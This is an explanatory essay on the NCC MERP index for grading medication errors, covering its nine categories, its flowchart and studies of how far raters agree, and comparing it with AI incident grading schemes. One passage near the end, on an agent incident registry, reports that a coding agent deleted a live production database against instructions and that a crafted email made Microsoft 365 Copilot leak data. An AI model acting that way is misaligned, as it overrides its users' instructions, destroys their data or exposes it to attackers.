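# The NCC MERP medication error index as a model for grading AI incidents

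## What the index is and how it grades an error

Several public databases collect AI incidents, events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, but they have no common scale for severity. Medicine has graded its errors since the 1990s. One of its scales, the NCC MERP Index for Categorizing Medication Errors, sorts medication errors into nine categories, A to I, mostly by what happened to the patient. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, and category I covers errors that may have contributed to a death. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body made up of professional associations, regulators and patient-safety groups, publishes the index.

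### From one hospital to a national index

The idea came from hospital practice. *Severity-indexed, incident report-based medication error-reporting program* (Hartwig, Denger and Schneider, 1991) describes how a large teaching hospital in Ohio handled its medication errors. Staff filed ordinary incident reports and then completed a second form, which recorded the type of error, the class of drug and where the system had broken down. Each error also received a severity rank based on the patient's outcome. In 1990 the hospital logged between 73 and 141 reports a month. Hartwig and colleagues acknowledge that the method missed many errors, but the hospital could use the ranking to identify the drug classes and breakdown points behind its worst outcomes. NCC MERP still lists this article as the index's only reference.

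The council dates from 19 July 1995, when the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for drugs, convened fifteen organisations, including the Food and Drug Administration and the American Medical Association. According to the council's own history, *25 Years of Building Medication Safety* (Gallagher and Melnyk, 2020), the members agreed on a definition of medication error before they built a scale. They defined it as a preventable event that may lead to patient harm or to inappropriate use of a medicine while a professional, patient or consumer has control of the medicine. Work on the index followed in 1996.

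In June 2001, the council approved a revised index and an algorithm, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that leads to a category (NCC MERP, *Meeting Summary*, 2001). The revision loosened the causal wording of the harmful categories and added pain to the definition of harm. It also replaced a descending list with a circle in which all nine categories take up the same area. For the latest revision, in October 2022, NCC MERP (2022) announced only colour changes. The fatal category went from green to red, and category A, where no error has happened, went from red to yellow.

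### The nine categories

The categories fall into four groups. The table paraphrases the current text, from NCC MERP (2022).

| Group | Category | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No error | A | Circumstances or events had the capacity to cause an error |
| Error, no harm | B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| Error, no harm | C | The error reached the patient and did no harm |
| Error, no harm | D | The error reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm the absence of harm, intervention to prevent harm, or both |
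| Error, harm | E | The error may have contributed to or resulted in temporary harm, and the patient needed intervention |
| Error, harm | F | The error may have contributed to or resulted in temporary harm, and the patient needed a hospital stay or a longer one |
| Error, harm | G | The error may have contributed to or resulted in permanent harm |
| Error, harm | H | The patient needed intervention to sustain life |
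| Error, death | I | The error may have contributed to or resulted in the patient's death |

The index defines four terms. Harm means impairment of the body's structure or of its physical, emotional or psychological function, pain from such impairment, or both. Monitoring means observing or recording relevant physiological or psychological signs. Intervention may include a change in therapy or active medical or surgical treatment. Intervention necessary to sustain life includes support for the heart and breathing, such as CPR, defibrillation and intubation.

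The index does not define "permanent", so users have had to do so themselves. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission, which adapted the index for its state reporting programme, counts harm as permanent after six months, according to its *PSRP 2015 Annual Summary*. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, a questionnaire study, set the threshold at a year, so the two would classify an injury that heals in the ninth month differently.

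### The algorithm, question by question

The flowchart that NCC MERP (2001) published has nine questions.

1. Did an actual error occur? If not, the event is category A.
2. Did the error reach the patient? If not, it is B.
3. Did the error contribute to or result in the patient's death? If so, it is I.
4. Did the patient come to harm? If not, the rater goes on to question 5; if so, to question 6.
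5. Did the patient need extra monitoring, or intervention to preclude harm? No gives C and yes gives D.
6. Did the error require an intervention necessary to sustain life? If so, it is H.
7. Was the harm permanent? If so, it is G.
8. Was the harm temporary? If so, one question remains.
9. Did the error require initial or prolonged hospitalisation? Yes gives F and no gives E.

The order of the questions affects the grade. Because the question about life support comes before the one about permanent harm, an error that leaves a resuscitated patient with brain damage is graded H, and the grade does not record the lasting injury. Questions 7 and 8 also provide no path for harm whose duration is not yet known. Oregon counts such harm as permanent until its final extent is known.

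The flowchart and the category text also conflict in one place. Suppose an error gives a patient an hour-long headache that needs no treatment. Pain can count as harm, and this harm is temporary and involves no hospital stay, so the flowchart leads to E. But the text of E covers only harm that "required intervention", so on a strict reading this patient fits no category. Oregon's version fixes this by redefining E as temporary harm that needed no significant intervention, and F as temporary harm that did.

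### One overdose, graded nine ways

An invented case makes the steps easier to see. A doctor orders 1.0 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid painkiller, and somebody reads the order as 10 mg. (Gallagher and Melnyk list stray zeros of this kind among the problems behind the council's first recommendations, in 1996.)

Category A covers hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm but have not yet produced an event. For example, a hospital order form that prints "1.0" where "1" would do belongs in A if no one has yet misread the dose as 10.

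A pharmacist misreads the dose and draws up 10 mg, but a colleague checks the syringe and throws it away. The grade is B because the error did not reach the patient.

In the next version nobody catches it and a nurse gives the injection. The patient has taken opioids for years, sleeps well and wakes up fine, and the hospital learns of the mistake only from the next day's stock count. That is C. If instead the nurse spots the mistake after ten minutes, and the ward watches the patient's breathing all night and finds nothing wrong, the grade is D. The drug did the same thing to the patient in both versions; the grade moved because somebody noticed. (A strict rater could object that the first patient required monitoring too and simply never got it. The text does not settle the point.)

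Now suppose the overdose harms the patient. If the patient vomits and is confused for an afternoon, a doctor treats the vomiting, and the patient goes home on the planned day, the grade is E. If the same symptoms keep the patient in hospital two extra nights, the grade is F. If the patient's breathing slows unobserved for long enough to cause lasting memory loss, the grade is G. If the patient stops breathing, spends a day on a ventilator and recovers completely, the grade is H. If the patient dies, the grade is I.

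The mistake was equally dangerous in every version from B to I, but the outcome varied. The index grades only actual severity, which is how bad the outcome was, and leaves out potential severity, which is how bad it could plausibly have been. This omission matters most in B, which includes both a tenfold opioid overdose and a vitamin tablet of the wrong strength if a colleague caught them. The council seems to have seen some difficulty here early on. At the June 2001 meeting that approved the revised index, members also decided that potential errors needed a closer look, and they assigned three members to do it.

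Researchers who want to grade potential severity have to adapt the index. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, a study of intravenous feeding in an intensive care unit for newborns and children, three senior neonatologists from other hospitals graded each prescribing error on the assumption that it had reached the child. That assumption rules out categories A and B, so the experts chose from C to I, without knowing the real outcome. The main analysis excluded any error that received three different grades. In such a study the categories keep their wording, but a G is a prediction of permanent harm, whether or not any child suffered it.

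"Near miss" also has more than one meaning. In the broad sense, it is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because someone stopped it. Both the overdose in the pharmacy and the one that the opioid-tolerant patient slept through fit this definition. But *Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents, no harm incidents*, a study of ambulance care that matches World Health Organization terms to the index, uses "near miss" only for categories A and B and calls C and D "no-harm incidents". The index has no category with either name, so two hospitals can assign the same letter to every error and still report different numbers of near misses.

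### What the wording decides

The nine categories grade only errors, not all harm from medicines. Gallagher and Melnyk give the example of a patient with no history of allergy who has a severe reaction to penicillin. The drug caused the harm, but the prescription was correct given what anyone knew at the time. The council calls this a non-preventable adverse drug event, and the index has no grade for it, even if the patient dies. The flowchart can mislead here, because a rater who truthfully answers "no" to the first question is sent to category A, which also covers the badly designed order form. Someone therefore has to establish that an error occurred before grading starts, and that requires a standard of correct use.

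Organisations that wanted to grade all harm have had to change the index's wording. Oregon replaced "error" with "adverse event", which need not be preventable. USC (2012), a University of Southern California manual for recording drug therapy problems, kept the letters A to I but changed the wording, on the grounds that the council's terms were meant for errors.

Since 2001, the index has required only that an error "may have contributed to" the harm. If the patient who received 10 mg of hydromorphone was already dying of pneumonia and died that night, the error would still be graded I, even though nobody may ever know whether the opioid mattered. This low standard suits a system meant to find weak points, because reporters need not prove a cause before filing, but it also means that a count of category I errors is not a count of deaths that errors caused. The flowchart is a little stricter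 than the text because its third question, whether the error contributed to the death, omits "may have". A doubtful rater could therefore answer no in the flowchart even though the error fits the written description of category I.

The index counts omissions as errors that reached the patient. Both the text of category B and a footnote to the flowchart state this explicitly, because a dose that nobody gave can easily seem not to have reached the patient. If a nurse forgets an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, the error is at least a C. Some publications describe category B differently. *Medication Errors in Psychiatric Hospitals*, a nationwide study in Saudi Arabia, describes B as an error in which the medication did not reach the patient. Read literally, that moves every forgotten dose from C or higher down to B. Pharmacy Times' *Decoding Medication Errors* (2025) places B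 among the errors that did reach the patient, and gives the example of a late anticoagulant that did no harm. If the delay meant the patient did not get a dose on time, the council's text points to C. Mistakes like these can affect how far raters agree, which researchers have tested directly.

The order of the top categories is the least intuitive part of the index. H ranks above G, so the patient who spent a day on a ventilator and recovered completely counts as a worse case than the one with lasting memory loss. The Saudi study calls H a "near-death event", a phrase that probably dates from before the 2001 revision. This wording suggests that the top of the scale ranks cases first by how close the patient came to dying, and second by what the patient has to live with afterwards. Many patients would rank the two cases the other way round. The order makes no difference for some uses, such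 as reporting in Oregon, where participating facilities must report every event from F to I. It matters when someone treats a rise from G to H as things getting worse.

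## How hospitals use the index and how far raters agree

Hospitals grade an error mainly to decide what to do about it. According to *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, a harm score often triggers the organisation's response to an event. The staff who file the report usually assign the first score, which may later change. Cohan and Ratwani (2017), in *Identifying Harm Events in Clinical Care through Medical Narratives*, give the example of a patient found on the floor of an emergency department with no visible injury. Staff record the fall as harmless, but a precautionary X-ray then shows a small fracture, and the radiology department changes the grade. Managers or safety officers eventually correct most such grades, but in the meantime the hospital may miss the chance to respond promptly.

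### Choosing what to investigate

Sorting matters because there are far more reports than anyone can investigate. Pennsylvania requires its hospitals and some other facilities to report every event that harmed a patient or could have. Kepner and Jones (2026) count 326,672 reports for the year in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*. The state grades all of them from A to I, not only the medication errors. It calls A to D "incidents" and E to I "serious events". Serious events made up 4.0% of the 2025 reports, or about 13,000.

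Ro (2026), in *Analysis of Serious Medication Error Events Reported to PA-PSRS in 2025*, used this dividing line to separate 303 serious medication errors from 46,380 incidents. High-alert medications, which are drugs that are especially dangerous when misused, featured in 47.2% of the serious errors and 14.6% of the incidents. The comparison is partly circular, since a drug gets onto the high-alert list because errors with it do harm. The accounts of individual events are more useful, because a hospital can act on them whatever letter the event received. In one, somebody took an instruction about "tube" administration to mean an intravenous line, and a medicine meant for a feeding tube went into the patient's bloodstream.

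Selecting reports by outcome leaves out incidents, in which the same mistakes did not harm the patient. *Near-Miss Event Analysis Enhances the Barcode Medication Administration Process* (Magee, Miller and colleagues, 2017) describes what a hospital can learn from them. An analyst at the state's Patient Safety Authority noticed that Blue Mountain Health System, which runs two hospitals, kept reporting near misses involving its bedside barcode scanners. A colleague watched the nurses at work and found that, to save mouse clicks, they were not clearing the previous patient from the screen before scanning the next one. The hospitals retrained staff, put stop signs on the mobile computers and extended the wireless network to rooms with poor coverage. Near misses in scanning fell by 52.9% between January 2014 and December 2016. None of Blue Mountain's scanning errors had reached category E, so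 an analyst who read only serious events would have missed the pattern.

### Counting grades over time

Gallagher and Melnyk write that the council also designed the index to help practitioners and institutions track medication errors consistently. But the council's *Statement on Medication Error Rates*, which concerns voluntarily reported errors, calls the use of error rates to compare organisations or to measure change over time "of no value". The original statement dates from 2002, and Gallagher and Melnyk's summary of it mentions only comparisons between organisations.

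The council gives four reasons why error counts differ between hospitals. Staff report more errors where management encourages reporting than where it punishes them. Organisations define errors differently, and some leave out those that never reach a patient. A hospital for the gravely ill uses riskier drugs than a rehabilitation centre. Hospitals that look for errors by observing staff or reviewing records find many more than those that wait for reports.

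Blue Mountain's figures illustrate the last of these. At one of its two campuses, reports of errors in giving medicines rose from 77 in 2011 to 210 in 2012, as its scanning software captured more data. Near misses rose from 20.5% of reports to 78.6% across both campuses. These increases probably don't mean that the nurses had become more careless. Across Pennsylvania, near-miss reports involving barcodes rose by 2,725% between 2005 and 2016, and Magee and colleagues take this as a sign that staff were identifying and reporting more of them. They take the later fall at Blue Mountain as a sign of better care. Both interpretations may be right, but the counts alone cannot establish either. The one about Blue Mountain is more convincing because somebody had watched the nurses and found a cause.

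Programmes still publish trends. Kepner and Jones report that serious events rose by 2.4% in 2025 while the most harmful ones fell by 5.8%, and they warn that such changes may come from variation in reporting. People can easily overlook that warning once a number becomes a target. ECRI's *Why benchmarking error rates is never a good measure of performance* criticises the accreditation body URAC's measure of dispensing errors, which treats a lower reporting rate as better performance. A pharmacy could improve its score on this measure by reporting less.

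Comparing the mix of grades inside a single hospital avoids some of these problems. *The impact of pharmacists’ interventions within the Closed Loop Medication Management process* compares errors that two groups of pharmacists found in a German university hospital. One group worked in the closed-loop process, a linked chain of steps from prescription to bedside. In that group, 56.5% of the errors were category B, while in the other group 68.2% were category C. The categories here mostly reflect how far an error had got before someone caught it. But the two groups may also have checked at different points in the process, which would account for some of the difference.

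### How far raters agree

Any such comparison assumes that people use the letters in the same way, and sometimes they don't. The German study grades eight errors E but describes them as having required initial or prolonged hospitalisation, which is the council's wording for F.

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that removes the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

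kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two pharmacists each sort the same 100 errors into harmful and harmless. Each calls 80 harmless and 20 harmful, and they give the same answer for 84. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "harmless" about 64 times (0.8 × 0.8) and "harmful" about 4 times (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68 matches. Their 84 matches are 16 more than chance, out of a possible 32, so kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The pharmacists agree on 84% of the errors overall, but only 12 of the 20 that each calls harmful are also called harmful by the other.

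Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters a lot for hospital reports because nearly all of them are harmless. With Pennsylvania's split of 96% to 4%, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 92% of the time. Ordinary kappa, however, treats every mismatch alike, so a disagreement between C and D counts as much as one between C and I.

The main test of the index is *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007). The United States Pharmacopeia wrote to all 550 contacts in the user database of MEDMARX, a programme through which hospitals report medication errors. Of these, 119 agreed to take part and 101 finished, or 18% of those invited. The published response rate of 85% is based only on the 119 who agreed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to grade 27 written scenarios with the index alone, a paper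 version of the algorithm or a computer version.

Overall kappa was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.81. The paper calls this "substantial", but such labels are conventions, and 0.61 is "moderate" on the scale that van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021) used for agreement among hospital physicians. The width of the interval is a bigger concern, because 0.41 and 0.81 would justify very different levels of trust in a grade.

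Agreement did not differ among the three groups, so the algorithm gave no measurable help, though with about 34 people in each group the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, the result suggests that raters probably disagree about the answers to the questions, such as whether a patient "required" monitoring, and seldom go wrong by losing their place.

The researchers then merged categories that raters could consider substantially similar. They combined C with D, and E with F and H, which left six categories. Kappa rose to 0.74, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.90 that overlaps heavily with the earlier one. But E, F and H differ mainly in how much care the patient needed, and the merged scale loses that distinction. It gives the same grade to an afternoon of vomiting and a day on a ventilator. A hospital deciding which error to investigate first would probably prefer the original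 scale, even though it is less reliable.

Written scenarios are also easier to grade than real cases, because real patients' records are often incomplete and the patients may have been deteriorating anyway. When five pharmacists and five physicians graded 30 possible errors from hospitalised patients, and also had to judge whether each error had caused the patient's problem, kappa across all ten raters was 0.25. It rose to 0.36 when the cases were sorted only into harm and no harm, which the index separates between categories D and E. Pennsylvania uses the same division to separate incidents from serious events.

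Disagreement remained after discussion. The pharmacists settled on one set of grades and the physicians on another, and agreement between the two sets was 0.30 on the full scale and 0.47 on harm against no harm. Kappa depends partly on the mix of cases, so the gap between 0.61 and 0.25 is not an exact measure of how much harder real records are to grade. But agreement in hospital data is likely to be closer to 0.25, because hospitals grade real patients' records.

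### Grading harm that did not happen

In *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2016) adapt the index to grade potential rather than actual severity, for a planned study of about 2,100 infusions in 16 English hospitals. Two trained members of staff go round a ward and compare each running infusion with the patient's prescription. If they find a potentially harmful mistake, they tell the nurses, who can then correct it. Because this stops some errors early, what happened to the patient is a poor guide to how dangerous the error was.

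The team rewrote the categories around what would probably have happened if nobody had intercepted the error. Category G, for instance, now covers errors likely to have contributed to or resulted in permanent harm. The team also split Category A into A1, for a discrepancy that is not an error, and A2, for a capacity to cause an error. Category E no longer mentions intervention, so the adapted scale covers the untreated headache, which fits no category in the original.

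The word "likely" in the adapted wording creates a new difficulty. Suppose an overdose will almost certainly cause nausea and has a one-in-twenty chance of killing the patient. A rater who takes "likely" literally would grade the error E, but one who asks how bad the outcome could plausibly have been might well choose I. Because one letter combines the probability of harm with its severity, the grade can fail to reflect a small chance of catastrophe.

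Blandford and colleagues also planned a second assessment, in which four experienced professionals score each error from 0 (no consequences) to 10 (death), and the mean of their scores is the error's severity. They describe this method as slower but potentially more robust, and averaging does reduce the effect of one unusual judge. Raters can't average the index's letters in this way, because the letters form an ordinal scale, which has an order but no fixed distances between categories.

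Individual judges can differ a lot. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three neonatologists gave the same grade to only 23 of 118 errors (20%), all of them C. Two of the three agreed on another 62. The remaining 33 (28%) had no majority, in most cases because the experts chose three different categories. Similar errors did not get similar grades. The experts were unanimous on only four of the 77 errors that involved too high a concentration of calcium for a peripheral vein. One order gave a day-old baby's age as 28 years, and the three experts graded it C, D and E.

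The experts had written instructions and the same case details, so missing information cannot explain much of the spread in ratings. The paper attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of judging a hypothetical outcome and to hospitals' differing standards in the absence of national guidelines. The final tally excludes errors without a majority rating. Nine of these had received an F from one expert, meaning that the expert thought the error serious enough to keep a child in hospital longer, but the tally goes no higher than E.

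### Luck or a safeguard

Another adaptation also covers only real events but divides category B by why the error did not reach the patient. In this version, which Cohan and Ratwani attribute to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, B1 is for errors that missed the patient by chance, and B2 is for errors that caregivers intervened to stop. Pennsylvania uses the same division.

In the tenfold hydromorphone example, the error is graded B1 if the patient goes home before anyone gives the injection. The hospital then learns that no safeguard stood between the syringe and the patient. If a colleague instead checks the syringe and throws it away, the grade is B2, which tells the hospital that a check worked at least once. The original index grades both events B. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) makes the related point that near misses in general expose weak defences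 but also show the informal ways staff make up for them every day.

That second kind of information needs a finer distinction than B1 and B2 provide. A colleague who happens to glance at the syringe and one who carries out a compulsory double-check both make an active recovery, but only the compulsory check is likely to be there next time. The CDC's *NHSN Biovigilance Component Protocol v1.3.1* (2011), which the US public health agency wrote for blood transfusions, defines a "planned recovery" as one that comes from a standard process or barrier. Its "unplanned recovery" category includes accidental discoveries and a "human lucky catch". The glance at the syringe would probably be B2 in Pennsylvania and unplanned under the CDC's scheme.

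Neither scheme records luck after the error has reached the patient, so the one who slept through the overdose still gets a plain C.

Summary figures can also hide whether staff caught an error or it missed the patient by luck. Pennsylvania's "Good Catch ratio" divides the number of events graded A, B1 or B2 by the number graded E to I, and a high ratio is thought to be a possible sign of a culture that reports hazards early. For barcode errors from 2005 to 2016, Magee and colleagues calculate a ratio of 65 to 1, from 453 near misses and seven harmful events. But the ratio counts errors that missed the patient by luck as good catches. It also leaves out categories C and D, even though nearly two-thirds of the barcode errors reached a patient.

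### Comparing published results

Even in 2019, when researchers had almost fifty classification tools to choose from, few studies that graded harm explained their method well enough for others to repeat it. Papers typically mentioned a clinical panel and cited a tool such as the index. Some used the index to grade actual harm, others used it to grade potential harm, and some did not make clear which.

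*Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a study of prescribing errors in children, shows what fuller documentation involves. Researchers first scored each error's potential harm and reviewed the patient's records if the score was 3 or more. They removed errors that had never reached the child and wrote a detailed report on each remaining case. A panel that included a paediatrician, a nurse and a pharmacist or clinical pharmacologist read the reports individually, then met 12 times to agree on what harm had occurred. The panel graded severity on a newer scale based on the index's framework, and separately judged how likely it was that the error had caused the harm. The paper calls the process laborious, which may be why few teams attempt it.

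Without such details, the same percentage in the same category can mean different things in two papers. In the neonatal study, a pharmacist corrected all 118 prescribing errors before anyone prepared the infusions. All of them belong in category B by actual severity, but 12% received a majority grade of E from the experts.

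## How AI incidents are graded now and what has been borrowed

The clearest documented use of the index in AI research also grades harm that has not happened. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, put 200 real patients' questions to six small language models, three general-purpose and three with extra training on medical material. Three other language models judged each answer for six kinds of risky language, such as doses, instructions to start or stop a treatment, and unhedged reassurance. They scored each kind from 0 to 5 by what could happen if the patient acted on it. A 0 means no potential for harm, a 3 means the patient could need medical intervention, a 4 means serious or lasting harm, and a 5 means a threat to life.

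The numbers come from an earlier framework for checking AI-written medical summaries. Doshi based the anchors, which describe what each score means, partly on NCC MERP's categories. Telling a patient to stop their insulin anchors a 5, and suggesting a saline rinse anchors a 1. The anchors follow the index only loosely. None mentions its letters, A to I, and the judges don't assess whether an error reached anyone, because they grade a text rather than an event. The scale does rank a threat to life above lasting harm, as the index does with categories H and G.

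An answer's overall risk is its highest score, not the sum of its scores. If a model recommends the rinse and also tells the patient to stop their insulin, the answer gets a 5, not a 6. Doshi does not add the scores because severity is ordinal, and a separate count records how many kinds of risky language the answer contains. But the evaluation averages the scores across the three judges and the 200 answers, which assumes that the steps between levels are equal.

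Those averages hardly differed across the six models, ranging from 1.24 to 1.43. Medical training changed the kind of risk more than the amount. The two models with extra training on biomedical text gave less risky advice about high-alert medications than their general-purpose counterparts, but made more overconfident claims. The third medical model, which was trained to follow clinical instructions, scored lower only on doses. The findings about high-alert medications and overconfidence are the least reliable, because the judges often disagreed about what counted as either. Their agreement on severity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was only 0.19 for high-alert medications and 0.31 for overconfident claims. Doshi had not yet checked the scores against clinicians' ratings.

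Other evaluations of medical AI use different scales. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a physician graded a model's errors from 0 to 7 on an Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality scale reworded to cover potential harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded wrong treatment steps on a World Health Organization scale with five classes, from none to death. The scales divide harm differently. Permanent harm takes up three of the eight levels on the first, while the WHO's "moderate" class can include both a longer hospital stay and permanent loss of function, which the NCC MERP index separates as F and G.

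Pennsylvania may already be applying the index to events that involve AI, since the state gives every patient-safety report a letter. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) explored such events in the state's database. Any letter assigned to them describes what happened to the patient, as it would for an event without AI. No AI incident database is known to grade its entries from A to I, and nobody appears to have published a proposal to do so.

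### What AI reporting took from healthcare

Proposals for AI incident reporting have also drawn on patient safety work other than the index. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists what organisations should have to report under a mandatory scheme. It draws on a study of reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. The healthcare systems were the National Quality Forum's list of serious reportable events, the Joint Commission's policy on sentinel events and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's common reporting formats. NCC MERP was not among them. CSET also took a warning from healthcare. Its earlier paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), concluded that voluntary reporting there had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

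Dixon and Frase want reports to cover seven severity factors:

- how acute the harm was
- how long it lasted
- how often it occurs
- how many people were exposed
- whether it fell disproportionately on some people or groups
- whether anyone can restore those affected to their earlier position
- whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out

The index grades the first factor and partly covers the second by separating temporary from permanent harm. It does not account for the number of people affected, because each grade concerns one patient. But the index does combine its few factors into a grade, while Dixon and Frase do not say how to combine theirs and leave a severity scale to later work. They reviewed twelve AI databases and documents and single out only one as having a systematic approach to severity, and it was built to assess uses of AI, not incidents.

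They also adopted the broad definition of a near miss, which applies whether luck or interception prevented the harm. The wording draws on World Health Organization guidelines for reporting medical events. Their example is a driverless car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the junction.

### The dispute over near misses

People disagree about whether a near miss should have its own class. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, held workshops on how to define an AI incident. Its *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023) includes notes from these workshops, where experts first ranked events in four tiers: hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. They later merged near misses into hazards because they found the two hard to distinguish objectively. The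 OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) has three classes for actual harm (incident, serious incident and disaster) and two for potential harm (hazard and serious hazard).

Dixon and Frase would require reports of near misses, because a near miss resembles an incident in everything but its outcome and can show what prevented the harm. They think voluntary reporting may suit hazards better.

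None of these papers compares its classes with the index, but the hydromorphone example shows how they would differ. In the index, the order form that prints "1.0" is category A, and the tenfold overdose that a colleague throws away is category B. Both would be hazards under the OECD's approach. Dixon and Frase would call the form a hazard and the discarded syringe a near miss, so their classes separate the two cases as the index does. But their near miss also covers the overdose that the opioid-tolerant patient slept through, which is category C in the index.

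The index separates A from B by whether an error occurred, which is usually a question of fact. Dixon and Frase use a similar test in the main text of their paper, where a hazard is a condition that has not yet led to an event. In their appendix, a near miss instead has "imminent potential for harm", while a hazard has only a reasonable probability of it. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the user ignores it, an event has clearly taken place, but people could disagree about whether harm was imminent. The OECD experts' view is therefore reasonable if the second test is used.

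The OECD's approach also usefully separates serious hazards from ordinary ones, which gives a rough grade of potential severity that the index lacks. However, a count of hazards would mix badly designed forms with errors that someone stopped at the last moment.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use levels of risk materialization, meaning how far a risk has turned into harm. Their working definition of an incident includes both near misses and harm events. On the NCC MERP index, harm events would correspond to categories E to I and near misses to B, C and D. Category A would probably fall outside the definition, since nothing has happened yet. Wei and Heim do not claim that the definition is ready for use, and they write that no consensus on the meaning of "AI incident" had emerged as of July 2025.

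An older severity field in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, grades near misses by what they nearly caused. Its "severe" level covers cases in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A driverless car that just misses a pedestrian can therefore get the same grade as one that kills her. The NCC MERP index, by contrast, grades only the actual outcome. The database field records potential severity well, but readers cannot use it to count actual deaths.

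### One rating for each type of harm

The AI Incident Database also supplies the reports for the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* A language model assigns the severity ratings. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* explains that each incident gets a separate rating for each of 13 types of harm, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. The original ten types include physical harm, financial loss, privacy infringement and harm to democratic norms. Psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse were added later.

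In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Simon Mylius, who developed the tool, describes an early version of the process. The model summarised the reports and listed the harms in them. In a separate step, it rated the severity of those harms from the list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. Mylius does not claim that a level for one type of harm is equivalent to the same level for another. The tracker's ratings therefore do not depend on whether a large fraud is worse than a broken leg, but they also provide no single grade for ranking the two incidents. The index can give one letter because it covers only harm to a patient's health.

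The lowest severity level, Negligible, covers both no harm and minor harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a scale adapted partly from Mylius's work, with written descriptions of each level. Its Negligible level runs from no injury to minor injuries and from no financial loss to just under $10,000. The tracker's Negligible level also includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. The index has four categories for events without harm, A to D, but in the tracker a near miss and a small loss can get the same rating.

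This can distort statistics based on the ratings. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from a version of the tracker dated 10 June 2026, which still had ten types of harm. For each type, they counted the incidents at each level and measured how unevenly the counts were spread, which avoids treating the levels as equal steps. Environmental harm scored highest, at 0.4612, and they suggest that the highest-scoring types may deserve closer examination when setting priorities. But their formula gives 0.4619 when every incident has the same rating, and environmental harm came first because nearly all the incidents had the lowest direct rating for it. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity.

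The reliability of the ratings is still uncertain. In spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful pilot, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a weighted kappa that counts a gap of two levels four times as heavily as a gap of one.

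The pilot's report calls that agreement "fair" and gives incomplete incident reports as one likely cause. Hospital raters had a similar problem with patients' records, and ten of them reached a kappa of only 0.25 on the full index. Neither figure supports much confidence in a single grade, and the two are not directly comparable because one kappa gives credit for near agreement and the other apparently does not.

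Several language models matched or exceeded the human figure for severity, but that figure was low and the comparison favoured the models. The pilot compared the two humans' initial ratings with each other, but compared each model's ratings with those the humans settled on after discussion, which probably contained fewer slips. With only ten incidents, the pilot shows that automated grading is feasible but does not establish its accuracy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has not yet completed a systematic validation study.

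### Yes or no

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler test, which is whether an event had a real consequence for a real party. Its 487 records are mostly about AI agents, which are systems that act through tools or with delegated authority. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, and the registry records this as a realized impact. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry records no realized impact in that case because nobody documented harm to a customer.

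Of the records, 184 (38%) had a real consequence. Kumar and colleagues stress that this share reflects what people disclose, not how often agents cause harm. NCC MERP objects to comparing error rates for a similar reason. Real consequences followed 92 of 110 attacks and attempts in actual use and 87 of 92 failures without an attacker, but only 5 of 285 vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed and demonstrations that they staged.

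A yes-or-no field for harm would record a deleted database and a death the same way. A "no" could mean that an attack failed, that an agent nearly caused damage or that the event was a researcher's demonstration in a test. A separate field for how the event became public helps to distinguish these cases, but it usually can't show whether luck or a safeguard prevented the harm, which is the distinction between B1 and B2 in Pennsylvania. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not describe how any safeguards performed.

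Missing information also limits how much detail a severity scale could add. The registry has fields for financial loss and for whether the damage was reversible, but the sources covered them too poorly for analysis. People who compile AI incidents from public reports often have nothing further to check, whereas a hospital can open the patient's record or examine the patient again.

### Levels that trigger a response

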